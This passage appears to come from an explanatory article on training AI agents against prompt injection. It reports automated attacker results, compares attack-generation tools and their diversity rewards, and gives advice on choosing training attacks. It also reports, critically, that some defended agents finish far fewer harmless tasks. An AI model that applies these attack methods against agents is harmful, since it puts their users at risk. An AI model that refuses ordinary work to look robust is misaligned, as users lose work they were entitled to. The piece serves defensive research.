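OpenAI also limited GPT-Red's final attack to a single message in these evaluations. A real attacker might plant text in several emails or build up to the harmful instruction over a long conversation, and the results provide little evidence about either approach.

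The improvement did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. In the multi-turn jailbreak test described earlier, which left out the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still revising the test and treats the results as a rough guide, but they are what one would expect if training mainly improves resistance to the kind of attack it includes. To resist an injection, a model has to recognise that an instruction comes from someone without the authority to give it, whereas a jailbreak usually comes from a user who has that authority, so the model has to recognise that the content is harmful.

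GPT-6 Astra, which continued the same approach, became more robust to attacks from outside OpenAI, but it improved much more against OpenAI's own attacker. OpenAI reports that the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a third of its former level. The two tests count success differently, but that explains little of the gap. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would imply that the chance of success per attempt fell by a factor of only about 3.5.

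OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities unaffected and that the model did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests. It also reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they are consistent with the reward, which the defender receives only for finished tasks.

### When more attacks gave less protection

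An attacker that succeeds often can still be a poor source of training data. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two published tools that train attackers to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026). Each tool attacked agents on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

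He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had trained on. Two of these could revise an attack about 250 times per task. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each model both by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour. The table shows the success rate of whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues built themselves.

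| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the biggest gap is 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The other gaps are only one or two tasks. These results are good reason to doubt that PISmith's extra attacks added protection, but weak evidence that extra attacks do harm.

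He and colleagues attribute this to many of the attacks being near-duplicates. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's attacker had earned credit for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text to the same trick. PISmith reduces its reward for variety once the attacker starts to succeed, which is when the attacker is most likely to repeat itself.

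To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the strategies in each collection, then rate from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a kind of attack that neither tool had produced. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score stopped improving after about 50 of its 250 training steps, although the tool kept collecting successful attacks.

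He and colleagues then trained their own attacker with an extra reward for new strategies:

extra reward = *S* × (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack succeeds, and *E* measures how well previously found strategies explain the attack, so a reworded copy of an old attack gets almost nothing extra. The score on the unfamiliar attacks rose to about 0.6 for Qwen3-4B, and agents trained on this collection were the hardest to hijack in all four settings. The collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, so a large collection is not a problem in itself. But the collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

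### Robust agents that do less

The low rates for supervised fine-tuning in the table are partly misleading. After this training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama finished only 15.5% of harmless tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that leaves most of its tasks unfinished gives an attacker fewer chances to redirect it. *PISmith* similarly reports that, of the eight existing defences it tested, the leading ones could not both remain useful and resist attackers that adapt.

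Reinforcement learning preserved more of this ability but still left Llama at 29.9%. He and colleagues suspect that the simple reward is partly responsible. An agent gets zero whether it obeys an injection or ignores it but stops before finishing its task, so the reward doesn't directly show which mistake it made.

Their remedy gives feedback on each word the agent writes. During training, the system compares how likely the agent would be to write that word if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to obey it. Words that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it earn a higher reward. The researchers also trained the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. With both changes, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of 97 harmless tasks, up from 60 before any training, and Llama also did as well as it had before training.

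The full method reduced the success rate of the stronger adaptive attack from 92.5% to 10.0% on gpt-oss-20b and from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed 90.0% of its users' tasks, down from 97.5%. The attacker was a model with only four billion parameters and had no instructions for defeating this defence, so a stronger or better-informed attacker might well do better.

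### Choosing attacks to train on

A developer should therefore sample training attacks evenly across families instead of in proportion to how often each family succeeded. Suppose the library assistant's developer has 10,000 successful attacks, of which 9,000 belong to one family, letters written in character, and the other 1,000 are spread evenly over 20 smaller families. If training draws attacks at random, each smaller family makes up only 0.5% of the examples. If it draws equally from all 21 families, each makes up about 4.8%, nearly ten times as much.

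A drawback of equal shares is that a small family may consist of false successes, which would then have far too much influence on training. People should check the small families first, and the developer may want to give extra weight to those that could do the most harm.

The training set also needs harmless material that resembles the attacks. For prompt injection, this could include web pages with ordinary instructions, such as a recipe or a form to fill in. An agent trained without such pages may learn to stop whenever a page contains instructions.

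Finally, the developer should reserve some whole families of attacks for testing. Holding back a random tenth of the 10,000 attacks would put about 900 letters in the test set, and an assistant that had learned only to refuse letters would score at least 90%. The same assistant would probably fail if the developer instead held back every question in Welsh.
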